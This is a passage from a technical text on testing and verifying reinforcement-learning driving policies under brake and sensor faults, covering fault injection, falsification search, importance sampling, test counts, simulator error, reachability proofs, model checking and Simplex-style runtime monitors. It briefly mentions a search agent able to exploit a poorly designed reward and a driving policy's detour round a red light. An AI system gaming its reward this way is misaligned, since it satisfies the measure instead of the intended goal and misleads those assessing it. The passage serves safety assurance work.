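Whether combined faults matter depends partly on how long the car keeps driving after the first one. Suppose 20 independent faults each arise once in 100,000 hours. If the car always stops within a minute of the first fault, a second will arise in that minute about 0.06 times in 100 million hours, which is rare enough to ignore for most purposes. If the car drives on for ten hours, a second fault will arise in that time about 38 times in 100 million hours. Faults with a common cause occur together more often than this, since one electrical failure can disable both a radar and a brake. Testers should therefore start with pairs of faults in components that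 share a power supply, a computer or a connector, and with faults that can stay hidden for hours.

The tests should include both kinds of wrong diagnosis. An overly optimistic estimate makes the policy brake too late, while a false alarm sends a healthy car into a fallback manoeuvre. If false alarms occur once in 1,000 hours, they start the manoeuvre 100 times as often as real brake faults do, so even a small risk per manoeuvre adds up.

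The test log has to record these two errors separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To find out, testers have to replay the situation without the braking.

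Developers should keep some fault types out of training and use them only for testing. A developer might train the policy on weak brakes and failed radars, and hold out a brake that stays on and pulls the car to one side. Holding out only a severity, such as 40% braking force, is a much easier test because the policy has trained with both weaker and stronger braking. Held-out types are scarce, though. If there were five and the policy passed on all of them, and the five were a random sample of possible fault types, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that the policy can handle at least 55% of fault types. If the developer retrains the policy to fix a failure on a held-out type, that type is no longer new to the policy, so the next test needs a different one.

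### From simulation to the track

Testing starts in simulation, where a crash does no damage and thousands of tests can run in parallel. The next stage, hardware in the loop, connects the car's real computer and brake controller to a simulated road. This exposes delays and lost messages that a pure simulation may leave out. The brake requirement allowed 2.7 seconds from when the queue appears to full braking, with 0.3 seconds in reserve. If the real brake controller takes 0.4 seconds longer than its simulated version, the policy can pass every simulated test and still brake too late.

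Hardware tests run in real time. At one minute each, 15,000 tests take 250 hours, or about ten days without a break. On a closed track, where each run takes 20 minutes to set up and complete, the same number would take 5,000 hours, so perhaps 60 tests are run there. A valve can limit the brake pressure, foam targets can stand in for the queue, and a safety driver can have a separate brake at full strength. Sixty runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, so they serve mainly to check the simulator's predictions.

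Testers should write down the simulator's predictions before each run. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop in 117 metres and it takes 130, the run has exposed an error in the simulator, even though the car hit nothing.

### Searching for failures

In random sampling, most runs test situations that almost any policy could handle. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next test. If the car came within 8 metres of a lorry when its brakes weakened at second 12, the next test might weaken them at second 13. Engineers call the search black-box falsification if it uses only the system's inputs and outcomes to find a case that breaks a requirement.

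Moradi and colleagues trained an RL agent to search for critical faults, meaning those that led to an unsafe gap or a crash. They tested a conventional system, a simulated adaptive cruise controller, which holds a set speed or keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. While another car cut in, the agent froze the velocity sensor at a value and a moment it chose. It found its first critical fault after three simulations, compared with an average of 15 for random choice. In 100 simulations it found 19 critical faults, compared with three for random choice.

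The comparison excludes the work of designing the agent, which took trial and error and would start again for a different system or traffic scene. Much of that work went into the agent's reward:

reward = (10 / gap)² + 0.1 × speed − time

At a gap of 10 metres the first term is worth 1 point, while a speed of 30 metres per second is worth 3. The agent could therefore score well by making the car go fast without bringing it very close to anything. The speed term still helped, since the agent found fewer critical faults without it. But a searching agent can exploit a poor reward just as a driving policy can, and a search for collisions alone would miss the Tartu policy's detour round a red light. Moradi and colleagues also warn that a search can find no failures even when some exist. Only exhaustive methods can rule out failures, and only for the model they check.

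*Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) describes a search for failures in a learned cruise-control policy. The tests included no component faults. The search varied two cars' starting speeds, the gap between them and the front car's target speed. After each round of 8,192 simulations, the researchers retrained the policy partly on the scenarios the search had tried. They did this separately with each of five search methods, then tested the final policies in 1,000 new scenarios in which the cars came within five seconds of colliding.

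| Method that supplied the training scenarios | Collisions in 1,000 risky scenarios |
|---|---|
| Regular grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

The most successful method, adaptive multilevel splitting, applies increasingly strict danger thresholds and keeps the scenarios that pass each one. A standard rule-based driver model had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios, although on average it came closer to the car in front than the learned policies did. This is the most important result for anyone choosing between a learned policy and a simpler option. To use adaptive multilevel splitting for faults, testers would add the remaining braking force and the time the fault begins to the variables the search controls.

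A search will also find crashes that no policy could have avoided. If the car has half its braking force, a queue stands 90 metres ahead and every other lane is full, the car will hit something. Testers should calculate the best possible outcome for each failure before attributing it to the policy. Unavoidable crashes still count towards the vehicle's risk, but preventing them requires better brakes or a lower speed.

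### Why the search's failure rate is not the road's

The best policy in Dagdanov and colleagues' test crashed in 2.7% of scenarios, but this is not its crash rate in traffic, because the researchers had selected the scenarios for their danger. Converting a search result into a rate on the road means weighting each test by how common its situation is:

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × failᵢ

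Here N is the number of tests, p(xᵢ) is the probability of situation xᵢ on the road, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the search would choose it, and failᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of real brake faults happen close behind another vehicle, and the search puts half of its 1,000 tests there. The policy fails 50 of those 500 tests and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, so the weighted rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%.

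The overall failure rate could be about 0.7%, seven times that estimate. Even with no failures in 500 ordinary tests, the failure rate in ordinary situations could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, and these situations make up 99% of real faults. Concentrating on hard cases leaves fewer tests for the common ones. Many adaptive searches also choose each test based on all earlier results, so q is unknown and the formula cannot be applied directly.

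A search does not always make a system safer than random testing would. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, consider a vehicle with a single flaw that causes failures at a rate q per real situation. After t random tests, with the flaw repaired if it appears, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If a search has a probability d of exposing the flaw in each test, the expected rate is q(1 − d)ᵗ, so the search is better only if d is greater than q. They cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of the defects each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A search could find many such defects without making the system much safer.

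The formula also assumes that a repair removes the flaw and adds no new ones. This is reasonable for a corrected line of code but doubtful for a learned policy, because retraining a neural network changes its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the brake fault arises once in 100,000 hours and the assurance case allows it to cause harm at most once in 100 million hours. The fault will arise about 1,000 times in those 100 million hours, so the policy may fail in at most one of 1,000 activations. If a policy fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5% when p is 0.001:

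n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The policy therefore needs 2,995 activations without a failure. Waiting for natural faults would take about 300 million hours of driving.

| What changes | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one fault type, no failures | 2,995 |
| The policy fails once | about 4,740 |
| The policy fails twice | about 6,290 |
| Five fault types, each with its own limit of 1 in 1,000 | 14,975 |
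| The same, with 95% confidence in all five limits at once | 23,015 |
| One fault type that arises once in 20,000 hours instead | 14,978 |

The five fault types need five times as many tests because passing tests with weak brakes doesn't show that the policy can handle a failed radar. If each fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and causes harm as often as its limit allows, the car will cause harm five times in 100 million hours, so the assurance case has to state whether the limit applies to each fault or to all of them together. The last row shows how much depends on the fault rate, which has to come from the component's service records.

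Testers need to decide in advance what they will do after a failure. If they plan to stop at 2,995 tests with no failures but extend to 4,740 if there is one, a policy whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. If the developer changes the policy after the failure, the test count starts again from zero.

A policy that barely meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. To have a 90% chance of completing 2,995 activations without a failure, a policy needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. Developers who expect occasional failures should plan a larger test that allows a few.

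The tests also have to be independent. Ten runs of one traffic scene with tiny changes may all succeed for the same reason. If testers run 300 scenes ten times each, the 3,000 results could provide as little evidence as 300 independent tests, which would support a limit of only 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses what an assessor may claim when independence is in doubt. It describes cases in which a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. A likely reason is that an unbroken run of successes could also come from tests that are near copies of one another.

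### From miles to activations

The best-known calculation of this kind, for ordinary driving, is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in America, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula above gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

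One reply was to count crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that about 1 million miles would be enough for a claim about crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent crashes from becoming deaths. This assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A fallback policy that rarely crashes, but does so at motorway speed, would violate that assumption.

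Another reply uses evidence from before the road tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let the assessor state a confidence θ that the system already meets a stricter target ε, and then assume the worst about everything the assessor has not stated. For a record without failures, their result comes to

n = ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / ln[ (1 − ε) / (1 − p) ]

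where C is the confidence required and p is the limit to be shown. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

For the brake fault, with a target of 1 failure in 100,000 activations, the same formula gives about 755 tests for the confident assessor and 5,190 for the doubtful one. The smaller number is only as credible as the reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those reasons could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned policy alone offers little comparable evidence, and simulations that the developer has already used to justify the 90% cannot also count toward the 755 tests.

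Service records have since reached the scale of the 2016 calculation. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reported that Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver. Those miles included crashes, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before release, so the record does not refute them. It does support claims about common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) described an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

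Rare events are still difficult to assess from driving data. For Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 5.4 million miles. Over that distance, an average driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but would still have a 30% chance of having none.

Even 271 million miles of driving provides only a small sample of faults. At 25 miles per hour, that distance takes about 10.8 million hours, and a brake fault that arises once in 100,000 hours would occur about 108 times. If a fallback policy handled all 108 perfectly, we could conclude only that it fails in less than 2.7% of activations, and that upper bound is 27 times the limit. The driving conditions may also not represent the motorway case, since Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

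### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can produce 2,995 activations in an afternoon, but engineers need other evidence that they resemble real ones. They have plenty of data to check a model of healthy brakes in ordinary driving, but the tests involve a car stopping from 110 km/h on half its brakes, for which they have much less.

Brake heating is one example. A 2,000 kg car at that speed carries about 930 kilojoules of energy, and its brakes have to turn most of it into heat. If a leak disables two of the four brakes, each of the other two absorbs about twice as much as usual. Hot brakes can lose grip, so the car may begin the stop with half its braking force and finish with less. A simulator that multiplies the brake command by 0.5 throughout would omit this further loss. If the force averaged 45% of normal over the stop, the car would need 130 metres instead of 117. A policy that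 always stopped 10 metres short of the queue in simulation would then hit it every time on the road, and running three million more simulations would not reveal the problem.

Tyre models have a similar weakness near the limit of grip, especially when one wheel brakes harder than the others. Damaged aircraft are even harder to model, because wind-tunnel and flight data describe the intact shape, and few of the many ways a wing can break have been measured. The drone policies that survived most of their simulated wing damage may have done so partly because of how the simulator represented the damage.

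### Measuring the simulator's error

The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues proposes a way to check a simulator against reality. Testers estimate the failure rate once from real runs and once from simulated ones. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by no more than a tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − α. The difference comes from chance variation in both sets of runs and from the simulator's own bias. More runs reduce the chance variation, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

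In the worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points is 0.83, below the required 0.95. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it only to 0.91. The team then improves the simulator, which gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the requirement. After 50,000 further runs, the simulated rate is estimated to be between 2.7% and 3.0%.

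That narrow range applies only to the simulator. For the road, adding the 2-point tolerance gives an upper figure of about 5%. The 500 real runs alone give an upper limit of about 5.4%, so the 50,000 simulations have improved the claim very little.

For the brake fault, the tolerance would have to be far below 0.1 percentage points, and this method would not work. Sixty track runs and 60 simulated runs would probably all succeed, so both estimated failure rates would be zero, but their agreement would be almost no evidence that the simulator is accurate enough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with rare failures and say that trust in the simulator also has to rest on the quality of its physical models and of its development.

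Comparing real and simulated stopping distances gets more information from the same 60 runs, because every stop yields a measurement whether or not it ends in a crash. Suppose the real car takes 4 metres longer to stop than the simulator predicts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. Testers can then rerun the simulations with an extra distance added to each stop. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they would exceed an allowance of 4 metres plus 3.3 standard deviations, or about 14 metres, in roughly 1 stop in 2,000. That is half the limit of 1 in 1,000, so testers have to show that the policy's simulated failure rate with the allowance in place is below 1 in 2,000, which takes 5,990 tests instead of 2,995. Sixty runs cannot confirm that the most extreme errors follow a normal distribution, so the assurance case should state this as an assumption.

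When engineers disagree about the physics, they can test under several models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a controller that starts with a set of candidate models, takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when observations contradict it. Testers can likewise require the policy to pass with brakes that fade quickly, brakes that fade slowly and brakes that pull to one side, and use track data to rule models out. This offers no protection if none of the models is close to the truth.

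### Testing again after retraining

When a developer retrains the policy, the earlier tests describe a policy that the car no longer uses. How much they still count depends on how confident the assessor is that the new policy is no worse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated this for a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. The new version needs about 19 million further miles if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, but about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% confident. The second figure is more than the old version needed in the first place, because the strong evidence from the old version supports the new one only to the extent of that 80% confidence.

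The same calculation for the brake fault starts from the 755 tests that the confident assessor required. After retraining, the new policy would need about 210 more tests at 99% confidence and about 1,930 at 80%. Confidence of 99% would be hard to defend for RL, because identical settings in the 2023 fallback study produced safe policies in some runs and collisions in others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), written for Dstl, considers data from earlier versions of machine-learning components unlikely to be usable at all, because nobody can explain what has changed inside them.

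More recent work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, shows how old evidence can still count when the surroundings change but the car does not. In their example, a car has driven through the winter and now faces summer conditions, which the assessor is 90% confident are no more dangerous. Completing 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaces about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so a developer cannot use its result to count the old policy's evidence towards a retrained one.

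Rerunning 15,000 simulations costs little, so they can be repeated for a new policy. The set should include every earlier failure as well as new random cases that the developer has not seen. Track runs are expensive, but many remain useful because they measure properties of the car, such as how far it travels on half its brakes, rather than the policy. These measurements stay valid until someone changes the brakes or tyres, or until the new policy drives in a way that the track runs did not cover. If the old policy always braked in a straight line and the new one brakes while changing lanes, the simulator needs new track data before its results for that manoeuvre can count.

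## Proving properties of the policy

A policy that passes 2,995 tests may still fail the next, because each test covers only one situation. A proof can cover every situation in a stated set, including those that no tester would think to try. It shows that the frozen policy, acting in a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings, satisfies a property such as "the car never hits the queue" from every starting situation in the set. The result applies to the real car only as far as the model matches it. If the brakes in the model slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the real brakes slow it by only 4, the proof can be correct and the real car may still hit the queue.

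### Checking one decision at a time

The simplest kind of proof leaves the car's motion out. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if

f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X

For the motorway car, X might contain every speed from 105 to 115 km/h, every distance to the queue from 120 to 130 metres and every brake estimate from 0.45 to 0.55. Y would contain every braking command below 0.95.

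Some tools turn the network and the property into logical constraints and search for an input that breaks the property. If they find one, the developer has a concrete failure to investigate. However, the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Other tools pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose the last layer computes the braking command as 0.5 + x − x/2, where x lies between 0 and 1 and the terms x and x/2 come from separate neurons. The lowest possible command is 0.5. A tool that treats the neurons as independent pairs the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and gets a range from 0 to 1.5, so it can't prove that the command is always at least 0.2. Splitting x at 0.5 and repeating the calculation for each half gives ranges of 0.25 to 1 and 0.5 to 1.25, which proves the property.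 But splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives more than a million combinations to check.

Some tools map the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, which shows developers where to retrain. Marzari and colleagues report that computing an exact map for an aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds. An approximate tool, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds. These faster maps miss about a tenth of the unsafe region, so an assessor could not treat everything outside them as safe.

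Policies that recognise faults from past behaviour are harder to verify. For a network with memory, a verification tool has to cover every internal state that a real history could produce, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem. HealthNet, the fault estimator from the robot experiments, is easier to verify because its ten-step window can be treated as one large input. A box of such inputs would still include impossible histories, such as a car that gains speed while braking hard on a level road.

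### Following every path the car could take

A driving policy can make an acceptable decision at every step and still leave the vehicle straddling two lanes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which concerns only a network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a moving system. Reachability analysis performs closed-loop verification by calculating a set that contains every state the system could enter.

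Suppose the car is travelling at 30 to 31 metres per second, with the queue 195 to 205 metres ahead. The tool bounds the policy's command over this box of states, say 0.4 to 0.5 of full braking. With healthy brakes, this slows the car by 3.2 to 4 metres per second every second, so one second later its speed is between 26 and 27.8 metres per second and the queue is between 165.6 and 177 metres away. The tool repeats the calculation from this new box. If the car has stopped in every final box and no box along the way touches the queue, the policy is safe from every start in the first box.

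The boxes also contain states that no car could reach. For instance, the policy may brake hardest at the highest speed, but the calculation pairs the highest speed with the weakest braking. These errors add up from step to step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that they were often severe in early methods. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the policy is unsafe, because the part of the box that overlaps the queue may contain only impossible states.

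Dong and colleagues found that an earlier tool, POLAR, accumulated errors so fast for an underwater robot docking in a cage that almost every starting region looked unsafe. Their version skips unnecessary calculations for neurons that stay fully on or off across the region. This tightened the bounds and cut the average running time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds. They then had a real robot dock in a water tank from a start they had proved safe. From some other starts, the bounds still spread until they touched the cage.

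A yearly comparison of such tools, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, gives an idea of the size of problem they can handle. These are some of the results for one tool, CORA:

| System | Hidden layers × neurons | State variables | Time covered | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a slowing car | 5 × 20 | 6 | 5 s | Proved | 3.2 s |
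| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 3 × 64 | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| The same robot, RL trained on sets of states | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking, RL | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

The car result looks closest to the motorway case, but it covers only a small part of it. The following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the car ahead slows gently, at about 2 metres per second squared. Covering speeds from 20 to 35 metres per second for both cars, in slices 0.2 metres per second wide, would take 5,625 proofs, or about five hours. That is feasible, but the proofs would still leave out lane changes, other traffic and emergency braking.

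Training the robot's policy on sets of states instead of single states made the proof run about 180 times faster, so a developer who will need a proof should plan for it before training. The spacecraft's simulated paths looked stable, but the calculated set of states grew so large that CORA could neither prove nor disprove stability.

A failed proof can also guide a repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed reachability checks to identify which of a controller's decisions to change, and patches only those. This could avoid the side effects of retraining. But the paper applies the method to controllers that engineers can write exactly as logic circuits, and most RL policies don't have this form. Control barrier functions, another way to keep a system in a safe set, avoid the step-by-step calculation but also need a model of the motion.

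### Calculating the probability of a collision

If another driver might cut in at any moment, there is almost always some possible sequence of events that ends in a crash, so no tool can prove that a crash is impossible. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a crash is. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes this method using a tool called Storm. Engineers model the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Adding the policy fixes the action in each state, which leaves a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines the next state. Storm then checks a property such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1".

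For the motorway car, five states are enough to show the method: far from the queue, at a middle distance, close, safe and collision. "Safe" means the car has stopped in time or the queue has cleared. The probabilities are illustrative.

| State | Policy's command | Next state, healthy brakes | Next state, half braking force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | No braking | Safe 0.4, middle 0.6 | Safe 0.4, middle 0.6 |
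| Middle | Half braking | Safe 0.8, close 0.2 | Safe 0.5, close 0.5 |
| Close | Full braking | Safe 0.9, collision 0.1 | Safe 0.4, collision 0.6 |

Let p(s) be the probability of an eventual collision from state s. It is 1 in the collision state and 0 in the safe state. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states:

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′)

With healthy brakes, a car that starts far from the queue has a collision probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. With half the braking force, it rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. The same policy therefore satisfies the property "collision probability at most 0.1" in the healthy car but violates it in the degraded one.

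A different policy would pass in both cases. With half the braking force, a full braking command has the effect of half braking in a healthy car. If the policy brakes fully at the middle distance, the car gets close to the queue with probability 0.2 again, and the collision probability falls to 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 7.2%. A model checker can also find the lowest collision probability any policy could achieve. If that were above the limit, the developer would need better brakes or lower speeds, because more training would not help.

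If a model is good enough to check a policy, engineers can also use it to calculate one, which raises the question of why they would use RL. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend toward calculating policies this way. In one example, policies produced partly by a model checker outperformed hand-designed ones in a real trial in which underwater vehicles collected data from sensor networks. A developer may still prefer a learned policy because it can use detailed observations that the simplified model leaves out, but the proof then covers the policy only as the model represents it.

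The five-state model also leaves out speed. A car with weak brakes will usually be going faster when it gets close to the queue, so its chance of stopping depends on what happened earlier. Adding speed to the state fixes this, but each added variable multiplies the number of states, and ten variables with ten values each give 10 billion. COOL-MC, which connects RL policies to the Storm model checker, reduces the work by building only the states that the policy can reach.

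The probabilities matter as much as the states. If each of the three factors in the 7.2% result is 15% too low, the true collision probability is about 11%, and the policy fails. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from simulations, as Imrie and colleagues did for the delivery vehicle with 5,000 trials. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the estimates would need to be far more precise, which would take the large sample sizes that testing requires.

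### Two recent applications to driving

Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, study delays between what a policy observes and what it does, a fault that leaves the brakes and steering intact. They trained a policy on a simulated motorway without delays, then added fixed ones. The probability of leaving the lane rose from 0.01% with no delay to 23% with a delay of 0.2 seconds and 63% with 0.5 seconds. A slow sensor link or an overloaded computer could therefore make a good policy dangerous.

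Su and colleagues model-checked a switch that hands control to one of two rule-based controllers when an observation arrives more than 0.1 or 0.2 seconds late. Their model represents the network only through probabilities, which they estimated from simulations and an assumed distribution of delays. Their tool checked a version of the model with 1.9 million states in 16 seconds, while the model checkers Storm and PRISM took 21 and 96 seconds.

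The analysis showed that no mixture of the four switch settings could meet one particular set of four targets at once. Testing individual settings could not have established this. For the best compromise at an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the model predicted a lane-departure probability of 17.2%, and simulation gave the same figure. This agreement shows the model reproduces the simulator, but it isn't evidence about real roads, because the simulator had also supplied many of the probabilities. The switch kept the car further from the vehicle ahead, but the lane-departure probability without it was lower, at 11.5%.

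Su and colleagues then changed the estimated probabilities by up to 15%. The median results stayed close to the original, although the spread widened. The stable medians are reassuring for a designer choosing between settings, but an assessor enforcing a hard limit needs rigorous worst-case bounds, which the paper leaves to future work.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses the model checker UPPAAL to explore every state of a simplified left turn at a junction. Before any training, UPPAAL took less than three seconds to check whether a safe path exists and whether one reaches the destination. If no safe path exists, a crash is unavoidable in the model, so this check could help testers decide which failures to blame on a policy. Computing all the safe actions took about 35 seconds. With an earlier version of the software, the time grew exponentially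 as the scenarios got longer.

Gu also deliberately made the model coarse, rounding positions to one decimal place and lengthening the gaps between sensor readings. UPPAAL still produced a set of "safe" actions, but in simulations limited to those actions, the car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than the chosen safe distance. This doesn't strictly contradict the proof, which ruled out only collisions and leaving the road. The problem disappeared with finer settings, so the danger was missed because the model was too coarse, and the proof could not reveal it.

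### When the fault changes the model

One benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' report shows that a safety result can depend on an assumption outside the network. A network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose from several accelerations that follow the advice. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that it avoids a near miss if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the same network and starting position, CORA finds a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

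A brake fault changes the model in the same way, and published proofs rarely allow for changes of that size. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. None of the 12 benchmarks in the ARCH-COMP26 report includes a broken or weakened actuator. One benchmark allows for an unknown error in a vehicle's acceleration, but only up to 0.0001. The motorway car loses 4 metres per second squared of braking, which is 40,000 times that error if the benchmark uses the same units.

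The most direct response is a separate proof for each fault. This is feasible for the car if a few quantities describe its condition. Ten levels each of braking, steering and drive give 1,000 combinations, and proving them all at 33 seconds each would take about nine hours. For the four-legged robot with 244 million fault conditions, even proofs of 2.3 seconds each would take nearly 18 years on one computer. The car must also identify the fault correctly to determine which proof applies.

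Separate proofs also leave a gap at the moment the fault begins. A healthy car at 110 km/h can safely be 90 metres from a stationary queue. If its brakes lose half their force at that point, it can no longer stop in time, so it is in a state that the weak-brake proof doesn't cover. To close the gap, the healthy car would always have to keep enough distance to stop with weak brakes. Otherwise, whoever makes the assurance case has to accept the risk that the fault begins when the car is too close to stop.

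A single proof can cover a range of faults, such as brakes that deliver anywhere from 50% to 100% of their normal force. The verification tool then has to account for stopping distances from 58 to 117 metres, and this wide range makes its bounds looser. Splitting the range into smaller ones, each with its own proof, helps because the stopping distance varies less within each. Between 50% and 60% of normal force, for example, it varies by only about 20 metres. Each proof also has to allow for errors in the brake estimate that the policy receives. None of these proofs applies to a brake that overheats and averages 45% of its normal force, because that is below the range they cover.

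Fulton and Platzer reduce the number of proofs by using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which can reason with symbols instead of particular numbers. One of their examples proves a simple property of a car for every positive acceleration A. A proof about braking could likewise leave the braking strength as a symbol. When engineers change a model's equations, the method can also change the proof to match.

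These proofs concern a simple control rule, not the neural network. While the car drives, a monitor checks that the rule allows each action the policy proposes. The proof therefore remains valid when the developer retrains the policy, whereas a proof about the network's outputs has to be run again.

A second monitor checks whether the model still fits the car. If the policy commands 30% braking, the healthy model predicts that the car will slow by 2.4 metres per second every second. A measured value of 1.2 rules that model out. Measurements are noisy, so the monitor needs a tolerance. If it accepts any value within 10% of the prediction, the proof has to cover a car whose brakes have 90% of their force, which needs about 65 metres to stop instead of 58.

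Checking the model in this way restricts the car even before any fault appears, because it has to drive as if its brakes were weak until the data rule that out. Fulton and Platzer's policy can choose actions that help to rule models out, which for the car would mean light test braking. Their guarantee also requires that at least one action is always safe under every model not yet ruled out. A car travelling at 110 km/h, 90 metres from a stationary queue and with no free lane beside it, has no such action if weak brakes are still possible.

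| Response | Main cost | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof for each fault | Many proofs, and a reliable diagnosis | An unlisted fault, or one that begins when the car is already too close |
| One proof for a range of faults | Looser bounds and more cautious driving | A fault outside the range |
| A check that the model still fits | Monitors, test braking, and caution until the data rule out weak brakes | A mismatch that appears too late, or a fault that fits none of the models |

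The three responses work best together. A developer could prove the policy safe for braking shares from 0.9 to 1, prove a more cautious way of driving safe for shares from 0.5 to 0.9, and use a monitor to determine which proof applies. Below 0.5, neither proof would hold, and the car would need a separate fallback.

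## Monitoring and overriding the policy while it runs

A separate fallback helps only if the car switches to it in time. Runtime assurance is the usual way to arrange this when nobody can prove the policy safe. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the policy's commands, and a switching rule determines when a trusted backup controller takes over from the policy. Engineers then focus their proofs on these parts, which are much simpler than the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this protection as a practical complement to testing and proof, since realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

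The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. A capable but unverified controller operates the system while a simple, verified one stands ready to take over. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the main controller regains control once the system is safe and stable. In other designs the switch is permanent. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) considers a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute.

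If a car's failing brake alternates between full and half force every half second, a switch that restores the policy after each good reading would pass control back and forth until the car reached the shoulder. A latched design, as Hobbs and colleagues define it, avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a stated condition, which here could be that the car has stopped.

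### Switching early enough

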